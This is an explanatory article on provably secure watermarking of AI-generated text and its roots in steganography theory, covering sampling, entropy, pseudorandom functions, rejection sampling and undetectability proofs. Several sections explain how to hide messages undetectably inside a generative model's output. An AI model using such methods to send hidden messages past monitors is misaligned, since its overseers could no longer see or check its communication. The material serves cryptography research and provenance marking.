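# Provably secure watermarking of AI-generated text and images, and the known sampler it rests on

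## How a language model samples text, and what it means to hide a signal in it

A watermark for AI-generated content is a signal in a model's output that readers do not notice but a program with the right key can detect. Google DeepMind has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also watermark text from its Claude models to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists nineteen Claude models whose text carries a mark.

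The theory behind these watermarks comes from steganography, a branch of cryptography that predates generative models and studies how to send a message without an observer being able to tell. Cryptographers had known since 2002 how to do this provably with any source of innocent messages that can be sampled at random, but nobody had such a source for human writing or photographs. A generative model is one, at least for its own output, because it produces that output by drawing at random from probabilities its operator can compute. Many provable watermarks and hidden-message systems rely on this fact, but they differ considerably in what they guarantee and in the distribution of texts the guarantee refers to.

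### From a prompt to a text

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text it has produced so far. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) uses the opening "The weather today is cold and" with four invented probabilities: 0.50 for "grey", 0.30 for "overcast", 0.15 for "gloomy" and 0.05 for "cloudy".

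A separate step then picks one token. One simple way is to divide the line from 0 to 1 among the four words, giving each a length equal to its probability, and then draw a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.50 picks "grey", one between 0.50 and 0.80 picks "overcast", and so on. The program appends the word to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end.

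*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm. The same prompt and preceding tokens always give the same list of probabilities, and all the randomness comes from drawing tokens from that list. In practice, operators can also set a "temperature" that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token. Even then, commercial services do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

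At ordinary settings, a model can answer one prompt in a great many ways. If each of a hundred steps offered two equally likely tokens, the model could produce 2<sup>100</sup> different texts, about a million trillion trillion, all equally legitimate. Whoever controls the random draws determines which of these texts appears.

### A message for a partner, a mark for a detector

There are two things one might do with that control. In steganography a sender picks a message, and a partner who shares a secret with the sender recovers it from the text. The observer to fear is someone who reads everything, such as the prison warden in the story with which the formal theory began. In watermarking there is usually no message. A company marks its model's output so that a detector can later answer one question about a piece of text: does it carry the mark? (Some watermarks also carry a few bits of data,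 such as a model version, which brings the two tasks closer together.)

Two partners exchanging hidden messages can agree on a model and a prompt in advance, so the receiver can recompute every next-token distribution the sender used. A watermark detector has only the key and the text. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define detection this way because a teacher with a suspicious essay has neither the prompt nor the model. Christ and colleagues treat this difference as basic. The probabilities depend on the prompt, so a detector without the prompt cannot compute how likely any word was when the model wrote it.

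Neither task puts anything extra into the text. Suppose that "grey" and "overcast" each have probability one half. A sender who wants to pass on a single bit can first encrypt it, so that it looks like a fair coin flip to anyone without the key, and then write "grey" for 0 and "overcast" for 1. The observer sees a word that a fair draw would have produced equally often. For a watermark, the coin flips come from a secret list that the detector also holds. If a text contains thirty such choices and all thirty agree with the list, coincidence is a poor explanation, since an unrelated text would match with probability 2<sup>−30</sup>, about one in a billion. (The toy detector knows where the choices fell and which words were on offer. A real one has to do without that knowledge.)

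This is why Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) can tell users that the text contains no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. The signal is entirely in the choice among acceptable words. The explanation compares this to a board game in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi. The game plays as it would with dice, but someone who knew the digits could check the moves afterwards and recognise their source.

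### Measuring the room for a signal

A watermark can hide a signal only where the model has a choice of next word. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica" and so can't carry a signal. Information theory provides units for measuring how much choice a passage contained.

The surprisal of an outcome with probability *p* is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, measured in bits. A fair choice between two words has a surprisal of 1 bit whichever word comes up. A word with probability 0.99 has a surprisal of about 0.014 bits, and its rival with probability 0.01 has one of about 6.6 bits. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal over its outcomes, each weighted by its own probability:

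H = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

The entropy is 1 bit for the fair choice, about 0.08 bits for the lopsided one, and about 1.65 bits for Raschka's four weather words. One can read it as the average number of random bits the draw uses.

The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, because the text's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Ten fair choices between two words give 10 bits, while it takes about seventy words of probability 0.99 to give one bit. A long text can therefore have nearly as little room for a hidden signal as a short one if the model was sure of almost every word.

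Entropy is the average surprisal over all the responses a model could give to a prompt, so the surprisal of a particular response can be far from the entropy. For example, a model might answer a prompt half the time with one fixed refusal and half the time with an essay drawn evenly from 2<sup>200</sup> possibilities. The entropy of the response is 101 bits, but the refusal has a surprisal of only 1 bit, which is too little to carry a reliable mark. Christ and colleagues therefore state their detection guarantee in terms of the surprisal of the particular output, which they call "empirical entropy". The detector generally cannot compute this number, because it depends on the prompt, which the detector may not have.

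Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the average entropy per token in Llama-2 and Llama-3, two families of models with public weights, and converted it into an effective number of equally likely next tokens. Alignment tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, cut this number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer it could fall from about 12 to 1.2, or from roughly 3.6 bits per token to 0.26. A passage gathers 100 bits in 28 tokens at the higher rate, but needs about 380 tokens at the lower rate. The exact figures are specific to those models and to a sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens, which itself removes some entropy. Still, the assistants that people most want to watermark seem to have the least entropy available for hiding a signal, and in most of the tasks tested,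 the entropy fell further as the answer went on.

### Keys and functions that imitate chance

The secret list of coin flips in the toy example has two practical problems. It must be as long as all the text the model will ever write, and the detector must match each text to the right part of the list. A cryptographic tool removes the first problem and helps with the second.

The tool is a pseudorandom function, which is computed using a secret key, a short random string of perhaps 128 bits. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, require that anyone with the key can quickly compute the function's output on any input, and that no one without it can efficiently tell the function from a truly random one, even if they can request outputs on inputs of their choosing. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) introduced the idea in *How to Construct Random Functions* and described it as random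 access to an enormous pad of recorded coin flips. Nobody has to store the pad, because the key holder can compute any entry when it is needed.

A watermark can feed the last few words of the text into the keyed function and use the output as the random number for the next draw. The detector has the same key, so it can recompute the number from the same words. The digits of pi would be a poor source because anyone can look them up. The keyed function always gives the same output for the same input, so a repeated phrase produces the same "random" number again, which causes trouble for some schemes.

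The security of these methods depends on the assumption that pseudorandom functions exist, which is true if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, and nearly all of modern cryptography needs them, but nobody has proved that they do. Practical systems rely on standard components such as the authentication function HMAC or the cipher AES.

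### Identical, or merely impossible to tell apart

Two distributions are identical if every output has the same probability in both. No test can then tell them apart, however much computing power it has. Cryptography often uses a weaker condition called computational indistinguishability. In this definition, a program receives a sample from one of the two distributions and answers 0 or 1. The distributions are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient program, the difference between the probabilities of answering 1 in the two cases shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the key length *n* grows.

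Distributions can pass this test and still be very different. A million fair coin flips have 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible outcomes, but a million bits that a pseudorandom function computes from a 128-bit key, on a fixed list of inputs, have at most 2<sup>128</sup>. An observer with unlimited time could tell the two apart by trying every key, but one with bounded computing power could not. Bogdanov and Rosen call such a pseudorandom distribution "extremely nonrandom" in the statistical sense.

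Whether an observer can detect a watermark also depends on how many outputs they see. If an operator draws one secret number between 0 and 1 and uses it for every answer to the weather prompt, a draw of 0.62 makes the answer "overcast" every time. To someone who sees one answer and does not know the number, "overcast" still has probability 0.30, as in the unmarked model. A scheme is distribution-preserving if a single output, averaged over keys, has the same distribution as an output of the unmarked model. But ten requests to this operator would return ten identical answers, which the unmarked model would give about one time in a thousand. Under the formal definition by Christ and colleagues, a scheme is undetectable if no efficient observer without the key can tell it from the unmarked model, even after many prompts of the observer's choosing.

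Undetectability has to be computational. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that no watermark can be undetectable to an observer with unlimited computing power. Roughly, this is because such an observer could collect many outputs and run the detector on them with every possible key.

### Four goals

The first goal is to leave the model's output unchanged. Experiments can support this only for the prompts tested, while a proof that a scheme is distribution-preserving or undetectable covers every prompt. Either way, marked output is compared with the unmarked model's output, so even a proof doesn't show that the text resembles human writing. This limitation matters little to a company marking its own product, but a great deal to someone hiding a message among messages written by people.

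The goal of detection is that a program with the key should find the mark in unaltered output or, in steganography, that the partner should recover the message. If a prompt allows only one answer, marking that answer would change it, so proofs can guarantee detection only for output with enough surprisal.

Soundness requires that the detector almost never flag a text written independently of the key, which protects people who never used the model. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses the Gettysburg Address as its example. If the text is fixed before the key is drawn, the chance of a false alarm must be negligible. The probability is over the choice of key, so the writer's style makes no difference. Detectors that work without a key, by looking for habits of phrasing, cannot offer this guarantee. Zhao and colleagues report that the error rates of these detectors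 come from tests on limited collections of text and typically stay above one in a thousand, and Christ and colleagues point to students falsely accused on the basis of such tools. Soundness does not, however, protect against a forger who studies marked output and then tries to get an innocent-looking text flagged.

The last goal, robustness, is the hardest to state. People edit text, and each edit can destroy part of the evidence. In Raschka's worked example, replacing two of a sentence's seven words lowers the average score to 1.71, below the detector's threshold of 2. No scheme can survive every change, because someone could replace the whole text with an unrelated one, which a sound detector must not flag. A robustness guarantee must therefore specify which changes it tolerates, and usually also how much entropy the surviving text must contain. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models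 via Robust Signatures* (2026) sets a demanding standard. The detector should still find the mark after an attacker, who may query both the marked model and the detector, approximately copies part of an answer and surrounds it with arbitrary text. Anthropic promises much less for Claude. Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place, and a rewrite that replaces every word removes it.

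## Secure steganography before generative models: a theory that needed a sampler

In 1983 the cryptographer G. J. Simmons described the problem of hidden messages with a story about two prisoners. Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but every letter between them passes through the warden, who will put both in solitary confinement if he finds anything that looks like a code. Encryption alone does not help, because an encrypted letter is conspicuous. They need letters that pass for ordinary correspondence and still carry the plan.

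Real wardens have altered messages as well as read them. *On the limits of steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) tells of a twentieth-century postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, in case the wording carried a signal. The recipient replied by asking whether father was dead or deceased. Theorists call a warden who alters messages "active" and one who only reads them "passive", and most of the theory is about passive wardens.

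### Measuring how far hidden messages stand out

A proof about the prisoners' letters has to say what the warden compares them with. Christian Cachin proposed an answer in 1998. Innocent letters follow some probability distribution P<sub>C</sub>, letters with hidden messages follow another distribution P<sub>S</sub>, and the warden has to decide which of the two produced the letters on the desk. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between them:

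D(P<sub>C</sub> ‖ P<sub>S</sub>) = Σ P<sub>C</sub>(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> [P<sub>C</sub>(*x*) / P<sub>S</sub>(*x*)]

This is the average number of extra bits of surprisal an innocent letter has when we compute its probability from P<sub>S</sub> instead of P<sub>C</sub>. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, which Cachin called perfect security.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) achieves perfect security without a key for sources with finite memory, in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. It also proves that some assumption about the source is unavoidable, because for certain sources, any system that hides a steady number of bits per symbol needs an exponentially long program.

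Letters between people don't have a short fixed memory. The early information-theoretic work also required shared secrets as long as all the messages the prisoners would ever send, and Cachin's construction depended on every ordering of the innocent messages being equally likely.

### The channel and the warden's test

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) replaced perfect secrecy with computational indistinguishability, requiring only that no efficient warden could tell letters with hidden messages from ordinary ones. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford published a revised journal version under the same title in 2009.

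They model innocent communication as a "channel", a probability distribution over sequences of documents. A document can be an email, a network packet, a photograph or the length of a pause in a speech. Given everything Alice has sent so far, called the history, the channel determines a distribution for the next document. The history matters because real messages depend on each other. For example, network packets carry consecutive sequence numbers, so a warden would soon notice a sender whose packets all had odd sequence numbers.

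The security definition is a game. The warden submits messages and histories of his choice to a closed box. In one version of the game, the box hides each message in a series of documents, using a secret key. In the other version it ignores the message and returns the same number of ordinary draws from the channel. The warden then guesses which box it was, and the system is secure if no efficient warden does more than negligibly better than chance. (The definition of an undetectable watermark by Christ and colleagues has the same form, with the unmarked model in place of the channel.)

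The warden in this game knows both algorithms but not the key. He can draw from the channel after any history, and in the journal version he may also compute the exact probability of a document. Alice can request a random next document given a history, and can repeat the request with the same history, but she never learns any probabilities. Hopper and colleagues considered this sampling access a modest requirement, since anyone who can communicate innocently is already drawing from the channel.

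### Drawing until the bit fits

Hopper and colleagues' construction uses rejection sampling, which means drawing at random and discarding the draws that do not fit. They credit earlier versions of this procedure to Anderson and Petitcolas and to Cachin, and they contributed the definition and the proof.

Alice encrypts her message so that its bits look random. She and Bob share a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible document. To send each bit, Alice draws a document from the channel, given those already sent, and applies the function. If the result matches the bit, she sends the document; otherwise she discards it and draws again. Suppose the bit is 0 and she first draws "See you on Tuesday", which the function maps to 1. She discards it and draws "Tuesday works for me", which maps to 0, so she sends it. Bob applies the function to each document he receives and decrypts the resulting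 string. He doesn't need to be able to sample from the channel.

The warden sees nothing odd if the function is balanced, meaning that the documents mapped to 0 have a total probability of one half. The encrypted bit then determines which half of the distribution to use, like a fair coin flip, and redrawing yields a document from that half in proportion to its usual probability. The result therefore has the same distribution as one ordinary draw.

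The function can be public in this version because security comes from the encryption. In another version, the function is pseudorandom, and Alice and Bob share its key. They add a counter to its input so that every position in the correspondence gets a fresh assignment of bits. This version does not need a separate encryption step.

### A greeting that fills most of the channel

Balance is hard to get when one document is much more likely than the rest. Suppose Alice sends the same greeting with probability 0.9, and the function maps it to 0. The remaining 0.1 is spread over many rare letters, split evenly between those mapped to 0 and those mapped to 1. The documents mapped to 0 then have a total probability of 0.95, and those mapped to 1 have 0.05.

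If Alice redraws at most once, and sends the second document whatever bit it maps to, the distribution stays exact. The first draw matches a random bit with probability one half, whichever document came up, so a document with probability *p* is sent as a first draw with probability *p*/2. Alice redraws the other half of the time, which adds another *p*/2. The total is *p*, so the greeting still appears 90% of the time.

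However, the bit often fails to arrive. When Alice wants to send 0, she fails only if both draws map to 1, so she succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or 99.75%. When she wants to send 1, both draws usually map to 0, so she succeeds with probability only 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75%. The average is about 55%, barely better than a coin flip. Hopper and colleagues prove that, for a random function, the success probability is 1/2 plus one quarter of the probability that two independent draws differ. Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues (2009) give a short proof in *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees*. The first draw fits half the time. If it doesn't, the second can fit only if it is a different document, since the same document would map to the same wrong bit. For two different documents, the probability that the first misses and the second fits is one quarter.

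Alice can repeat each bit and let Bob take a majority vote. With a success rate of 55%, she would need roughly 600 letters to send one bit with 99% reliability. Even if the channel never repeats a document, the success rate with one redraw cannot exceed 75%.

She could instead keep redrawing until the bit matches, so that every bit arrives. But when the bit is 1 she never sends the greeting, and when it is 0 she sends it with probability 0.9/0.95, so its overall frequency drops from 90% to about 47%. A warden who expects about 90 greetings in a hundred letters can detect the change by counting them. In Cachin's measure, just noting whether each letter is the greeting gives the warden about 0.59 bits of relative entropy per letter.

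The 2002 paper had the same difficulty. Its keyed construction allowed as many redraws as the key has bits, and according to the proof, the output would follow the channel exactly if the function were truly random. The greeting is a counterexample, because redrawing it never changes the bit it maps to. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, report that the original analysis was flawed. The journal version permits only one redraw, for which the distribution is exact.

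A common remedy is to treat several letters as one document. The relevant quantity is min-entropy, the surprisal of the most likely document, which is only 0.15 bits for the greeting. A run of one hundred independent letters has a min-entropy of about 15 bits, so no run has a probability above 0.003%. A keyed function on such runs is close to balanced, but Alice then has to discard and redraw a hundred letters at a time.

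### What secrecy requires

The construction needs a pseudorandom function, and therefore a one-way function, as well as samples from the channel. Hopper and colleagues prove that every secure system needs both a one-way function and channel samples.

The 2002 paper derives the first result from encryption. If the warden cannot tell Alice's letters from innocent ones, which contain no message, then he cannot learn the message from them. A secure system is therefore also a secret-key encryption scheme, and earlier work had shown that such schemes imply one-way functions. The journal version gives a more detailed argument, using a random message much longer than the key. Anyone with the letters and the key could decode the message, so given the letters, the message has hardly more entropy than the key. Given unrelated innocent letters instead, it would have its full entropy. An efficient warden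 can't tell these two situations apart. A distribution that he can't tell from one with more entropy is enough to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random.

Kiayias and colleagues built a "one-time" system, the steganographic counterpart of the one-time pad, whose security needs no unproven assumption as long as the key grows in proportion to the message. *Public-Key Steganography*, by von Ahn and Hopper, lets two people who have never shared a secret exchange hidden messages, but no such scheme can be secure against a warden with unlimited computing power.

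A short proof shows that secure steganography requires a sampler. Suppose a secure system runs as an ordinary program, with no outside source of documents. When the program is run on a random key, a random message and some history, the first document it produces must be indistinguishable from a real draw from the channel. Otherwise, the warden could detect the system by looking at first documents. Running the program and keeping only the first document is therefore a way to sample from the channel.

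### The price of having only samples

Sending one bit per document is slow. To send *w* bits at once, Alice can have the function assign a *w*-bit string to every document and redraw until the string matches the bits she wants to hide. A random document matches with probability 2<sup>−*w*</sup>, so she needs about 2<sup>*w*</sup> draws. Hiding 8 bits takes around 256 draws, and 20 bits takes around a million.

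Dedić and colleagues prove that no method avoids this growth if the sender knows only the channel's min-entropy and must otherwise rely on drawing samples. A system that is close to perfectly secure and reliable needs an average of at least about 2<sup>*w*</sup>/(2e) draws per document, where e is about 2.718. For 20 bits, that is about 190,000 draws.

The proof considers channels in which the legitimate documents are a secret random subset of all possible ones. If Alice sends only documents she has drawn from the channel, a small number of draws can be combined into too few sequences to cover most of the messages she might want to send. If she instead makes up a document, it is probably not legitimate. When one in a thousand possible documents is legitimate, a warden who can recognise legitimate documents will miss an invented one with probability at most one in a thousand.

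The bound is nearly tight. Dedić and colleagues and, independently, Hopper found a system that needs about 2<sup>*w*</sup> draws and keeps the distribution exact even for channels like the one with the greeting. Alice's function also takes as input a count of how often the same document has come up in the current search. A second greeting then gets a new string of bits and another chance to match, so the search no longer favours rare letters. Bob cannot see the count and assumes it was 1, so he decodes wrongly when Alice sends a repeat. The error probability per document is about 2<sup>*w*−*h*</sup>, where *h* is the min-entropy. With *h* = 30 and *w* = 8, Bob misreads about one document in four million.

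The work is exponential because the scheme treats the source as a black box. Hopper and colleagues also describe a system in which the source is a program that Alice and Bob can both run. The program turns a string of random bits into a document, and the same string always gives the same document. To send the bit 1, Alice computes a pseudorandom string from the key, the counter and the bit 1, runs the program on it and sends the output. Bob computes the documents for 0 and for 1 and checks which one arrived. Alice never redraws, and each document she sends is an ordinary output of the program.

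Bob gets confused only if the two candidates are identical. In the greeting example, this happens with probability 0.81 for a single letter. Using 22 independent letters per bit brings the chance of confusion below 1%, compared with the 600 letters needed before.

Hopper and colleagues designed this system for an active warden. If the warden changes "dead" to "deceased", Bob can still accept the letter if it is close enough to one of his two candidates. With *n* letters per bit, the chance of failure is at most δ<sup>*n*</sup>, where δ bounds the probability that an unrelated draw is close enough to the letter the warden sends on. δ must be below 1, so the warden must not be free to replace letters entirely. Hopper and colleagues thought the system was probably impractical and offered it as a proof that robust steganography was possible.

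A sender with the explicit distribution, the probabilities themselves, can escape the exponential cost as well. The lower bound doesn't apply to that case.

### When the sampler is wrong

All these proofs compare the messages that carry hidden text with the sampler's output. If the sampler is faulty, those messages match its faulty distribution, but the warden compares them with real letters and may notice the difference. Hopper and colleagues called the sampler the weakest point of their constructions and warned that the proofs hold only if it is perfect. For example, a person asked to write an email again, as if for the first time, may not be able to produce an independent draw.

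Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich (2006), in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, studied a sampler that chooses each document based on only the last few in the history. They proved that von Ahn and Hopper's public-key system stays secure with such a sampler if and only if the real source is indistinguishable from one in which each document depends on only that many previous documents. Otherwise, a test that distinguishes the two sources also detects the hidden messages.

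One of their examples uses a camera pointed at a still scene. Repeated photographs of the scene differ slightly. Alice can cut them into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels and assemble a composite, choosing for each position a tile that gives the right bit. This sampler ignores neighbouring tiles, so it is secure only if the variations in different tiles are independent.

Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich constructed an artificial source to show how much damage a small omission can do. Each document contains a random number and a digital signature, a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The signature covers the document's own random number and those in a fixed number of preceding documents, say ten. A sampler that looks back only nine documents lacks one of the numbers it needs, so its signatures are almost always invalid. A sender who has a collection of genuine sequences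 can only replay them. A warden who asks for one more sequence than the collection holds will receive either a duplicate or an invalid signature, and so detects the system almost every time. The result assumes that computing discrete logarithms, a standard problem in number theory, is hard.

Real letters don't contain signatures of this kind, and a sampler that misses part of the history won't necessarily fail this badly on ordinary text. But the example shows that a sampler can miss only a little of the history and still be very insecure.

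### No sampler for prose or photographs

In 2006, Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich wrote that nobody knew of a naturally occurring distribution that could be sampled conditionally on its history. In their example, a sampler given the tiles of a teddy bear picture that show the ears would have to produce many different noses, each as likely as it would be in real pictures with those ears. Some artificial distributions, such as the output of an encryption program, were easy to sample perfectly, but prisoners who exchanged random-looking strings would attract the attention they wanted to avoid.

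A camera provides samples of a sort, and Dedić and colleagues discuss photographs of city scenes. A sender can take as many as needed, but nobody could reasonably be expected to know an efficient program that turned random bits into such photographs. With only the camera, hiding 8 bits in a photograph would mean taking around 256 photographs and keeping one. The photographs would also have to be independent draws, given everything the sender had already sent. For prose, the available source was a person, who would have to write hundreds of independent versions of the same email.

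Practical systems therefore started from an existing file and changed it. A popular method replaced the least significant bits of an image with an encrypted message. A pixel's brightness is typically a number from 0 to 255, stored in eight bits, and changing the last bit alters the brightness by one step, which the eye cannot see. The method seemed safe because these last bits looked random. But Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich recount that in 2001 Moskowitz, Longdon and Chang showed that the last bit of a pixel correlates strongly with the first. Encrypted bits have no such correlation, so a statistical test can reveal the change.

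Hopper and colleagues suspected that many such failures had a common cause. Most proposals took a single file as input and ignored the distribution it came from. A few systems tried to model that distribution. Phil Sallee's 2003 method for JPEG images had the sender and receiver estimate it, so the method's secrecy depended on how good the estimate was. Filler, in a dissertation on imperfect steganography, accepted that every system built for real digital media fell short of perfect security in practice.

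## What a generative model supplies, and the argument built on it

Generative models gave steganographers the sampler they had lacked. In *When Provably Secure Steganography Meets Generative Models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) pointed out that once training has fixed a model's parameters, everything it generates follows one distribution, and anyone who runs the model can sample from it. Autoregressive models build their output piece by piece and also compute the probability of every possible next piece. They include language models and WaveNet, the speech generator that Chen and colleagues used. Other models turn an array of random numbers, called the latent, into a whole picture. Many of these provide samples but no practical way to compute how probable a particular picture was.

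### Four kinds of access

With the weakest kind of access, a program can only draw samples. It sends a prompt and receives a finished output, and it can repeat this, but it never receives any probabilities. Alice had this kind of access in the rejection-sampling scheme of Hopper and colleagues.

A program may also be able to choose the random numbers, called the latent, that the model turns into an output. Chen and colleagues use this to hide a message in a picture. Each number in the latent normally comes from a bell curve. To hide one bit per number, the sender draws a negative number for 0 and a positive one for 1. To hide *p* bits per number, the sender divides the curve into 2<sup>*p*</sup> slices of equal probability and draws from the slice that the bits select. The sender encrypts the message first, so its bits look like fair coin flips, and the latent and the picture look like ordinary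 ones. The sender runs the model once, whereas rejection sampling needs about 2<sup>*w*</sup> draws to hide *w* bits. The receiver must work back from the picture to the latent. Reversible models allow this directly, and for others Chen and colleagues train a second network to estimate the latent.

With the explicit distribution, a program can read the probability of every possible next token before choosing one. It can use these probabilities to generate any number of samples, but estimating probabilities from samples is much harder. For an answer that comes up once in 2<sup>100</sup> samples, this would take roughly 2<sup>100</sup> samples.

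The receiver may also have the explicit distribution if they have the same model, prompt and sampling settings. In *Discop*, Ding, Chen and colleagues describe a system in which the sender and receiver also share a random number generator and its seed. The receiver can then replay each step and work out which choice the sender made.

### Who has which

| Party | Draws for the prompt | Choice of random numbers | Next-token probabilities |
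|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a hosted model | yes | yes | yes |
| Customer of a hosted model | yes | usually no | usually no |
| Anyone running open weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Partner with the same model, prompt and settings | yes | yes | yes |
| Detector with the key and a pasted paragraph | no | no | no |

Providers have a reason to withhold the probabilities from their customers. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who stole parts of a commercial language model through an interface that revealed its scores for each token. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) reports that image services typically withhold the latent too.

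Even a detector run by the model's operator lacks the prompt, and therefore the token probabilities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed a watermark for language models at OpenAI in 2022, the first as far as he knows. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a reader asked him how a detector could cope with an answer posted without the question or the opening lines. Aaronson replied that this was the main technical problem his scheme solved. The key favours certain sequences of tokens whatever their probabilities were, so the detector needs only the key and the text.

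### What draws alone can do

A customer can still add a mark by choosing among several outputs. Bahri and Wieting's program draws *m* short continuations of a text, scores each one with a secret key and keeps the winner. The scoring rule accounts for duplicates, so a continuation drawn *c* times wins with probability *c*/*m*. Each text then has its usual distribution if the scores of different candidates are independent. Bahri and Wieting acknowledge that this assumption can fail badly, such as when the phrases within a candidate are strongly correlated.

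Selection has a price, which Yossef and colleagues state as an inequality. If a program picks one of *N* independent draws, then

detection rate ≤ *N* × false-positive rate

The detector can flag the chosen output only if it would have flagged at least one of the *N* candidates, each of which is an ordinary draw. With 32 candidates, a detector that catches 90% of marked images must also flag at least 2.8% of unmarked images from the same model. To catch half of the marked images while flagging only one unmarked image in a million, the program would need at least 500,000 draws per image.

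Yossef and colleagues therefore test several images from the same source together. With 32 candidates per image, a marked image scored higher than an unmarked one 92% of the time, and for batches of ten the figure was 100%, to three decimal places. A program that builds a text from short pieces can instead make a fresh selection for each piece. Each selection multiplies the limiting factor by *N*, so twenty choices between two candidates raise it to 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million.

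### Knowing when enough randomness has accumulated

Christ and colleagues' algorithm draws the first tokens normally and adds up their surprisals, which it computes from the model's explicit distribution because draws alone are not enough. Once the total is high enough, the algorithm feeds the text so far into the keyed function and starts marking the tokens that follow. By then the opening is so improbable that the model is very unlikely to produce it again, so the function will almost never receive the same input twice.

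An algorithm that can only draw samples from the model cannot determine when it has reached that point. If it draws a billion answers and no two are alike, the model might be choosing among 2<sup>80</sup> equally likely answers or among 2<sup>200</sup>. The observer also chooses the prompts, and can ask for something the model always answers in the same words. Christ and colleagues note that earlier steganographic schemes generally assumed enough entropy in the channel or lost their security when there was too little. Their own algorithm does not watermark a predictable answer, because the total never reaches the threshold.

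### The argument in four premises

Most provable watermarks for language models rest on some version of the following argument:

1. Every output is a draw from a distribution that the operator can compute.
2. The operator supplies the random numbers that decide the draw.
3. An output counts as innocent if it follows the model's own distribution.
4. Without the key, no efficient test can tell keyed pseudorandom numbers from random ones.

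Therefore, no efficient observer without the key can tell marked output from unmarked output.

The proof shows that an observer who could tell marked texts from unmarked ones could be used to break the pseudorandom function. An attacker takes numbers from an unknown source, uses them to draw tokens from the model, and shows the texts to the observer. If the numbers come from the keyed function, the texts are marked, and if they are truly random, the texts are ordinary. The observer's answer therefore reveals the source, which a pseudorandom function is supposed to make impossible. The attacker must run the sampler on numbers they supply, which nobody can do with a human writer.

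A proof of undetectability also rules out a loss of quality on every efficient test that does not use the key, including tests that nobody has tried. If marked text scored lower on a benchmark, anyone could use the benchmark to tell it from unmarked text.

### Temperature, truncation and rounding

Operators rarely sample from a model's raw probabilities. They set a temperature, and many also discard the least likely tokens. The argument still holds as long as the watermark uses the adjusted probabilities and its output is compared with unmarked output at the same settings.

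Low temperature settings reduce the randomness available to carry a watermark signal. A temperature of 0.2 raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results. In Raschka's weather example, the probability of "grey" then rises from 0.50 to about 0.93, and the entropy of the choice falls from 1.65 bits to about 0.4. At temperature 0 the sampler always picks the most likely token, so a watermark that preserves the output distribution can't leave any trace.

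The argument fails if the marking program makes its own changes to the model's probabilities. Ding and colleagues found such changes in published code for hiding messages with language models. Before each draw, the code cut off unlikely tokens, rescaled and rounded the remaining probabilities, then adjusted the list again. Suppose such a program drops "cloudy", which has probability 0.05, from the weather example. The unmarked model would produce the word in about five of every hundred answers, and the chance of it appearing in none of them is only 0.6%. An observer could notice its absence without knowing the key.

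Some generation methods do not draw from the model's distribution. Beam search, for example, develops several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Bahri and Wieting say their guarantee does not cover beam search.

### Who supplies the random numbers

A hosted service draws tokens on its own machines, so the operator controls the randomness. When a company publishes a model's weights, whoever runs the model controls the randomness. Users can leave out any watermarking code and draw tokens with their own random numbers. Researchers have tried to put the watermark into the weights themselves, which requires a different kind of argument.

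Whoever runs the model can also choose to mark its output. Mahesh Balan, commenting on Aaronson's post, describes a plan at Claremont Graduate University to have students use an open model on the university's own hardware for programming and research assignments. The university intends to watermark the output to check that students' work came from that model. As the operator, the university controls the random numbers. Students could still use a different model at home, but their work would lack the mark.

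### Perfect relative to which distribution

A language model is only an approximate sampler for human writing, but it is by definition a perfect sampler for its own output. That is enough for a watermark, because the company only needs to know whether the mark has changed the model's output. A model that overuses certain phrases does so with or without the mark.

Someone hiding a message has a harder task, because the warden compares each letter with what the correspondents would normally send. Let the warden's advantage be the difference between the probabilities of raising the alarm for two kinds of letter. For any test the warden might use,

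advantage(hidden vs. human) ≤ advantage(hidden vs. model) + advantage(model vs. human)

The proofs show that a distinguisher has only a negligible advantage in telling letters with hidden messages from ordinary model output. Its advantage in telling model output from human writing can still be large. That depends on how well the model imitates people, which cryptography does not address. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich's warning about imperfect samplers applies here.

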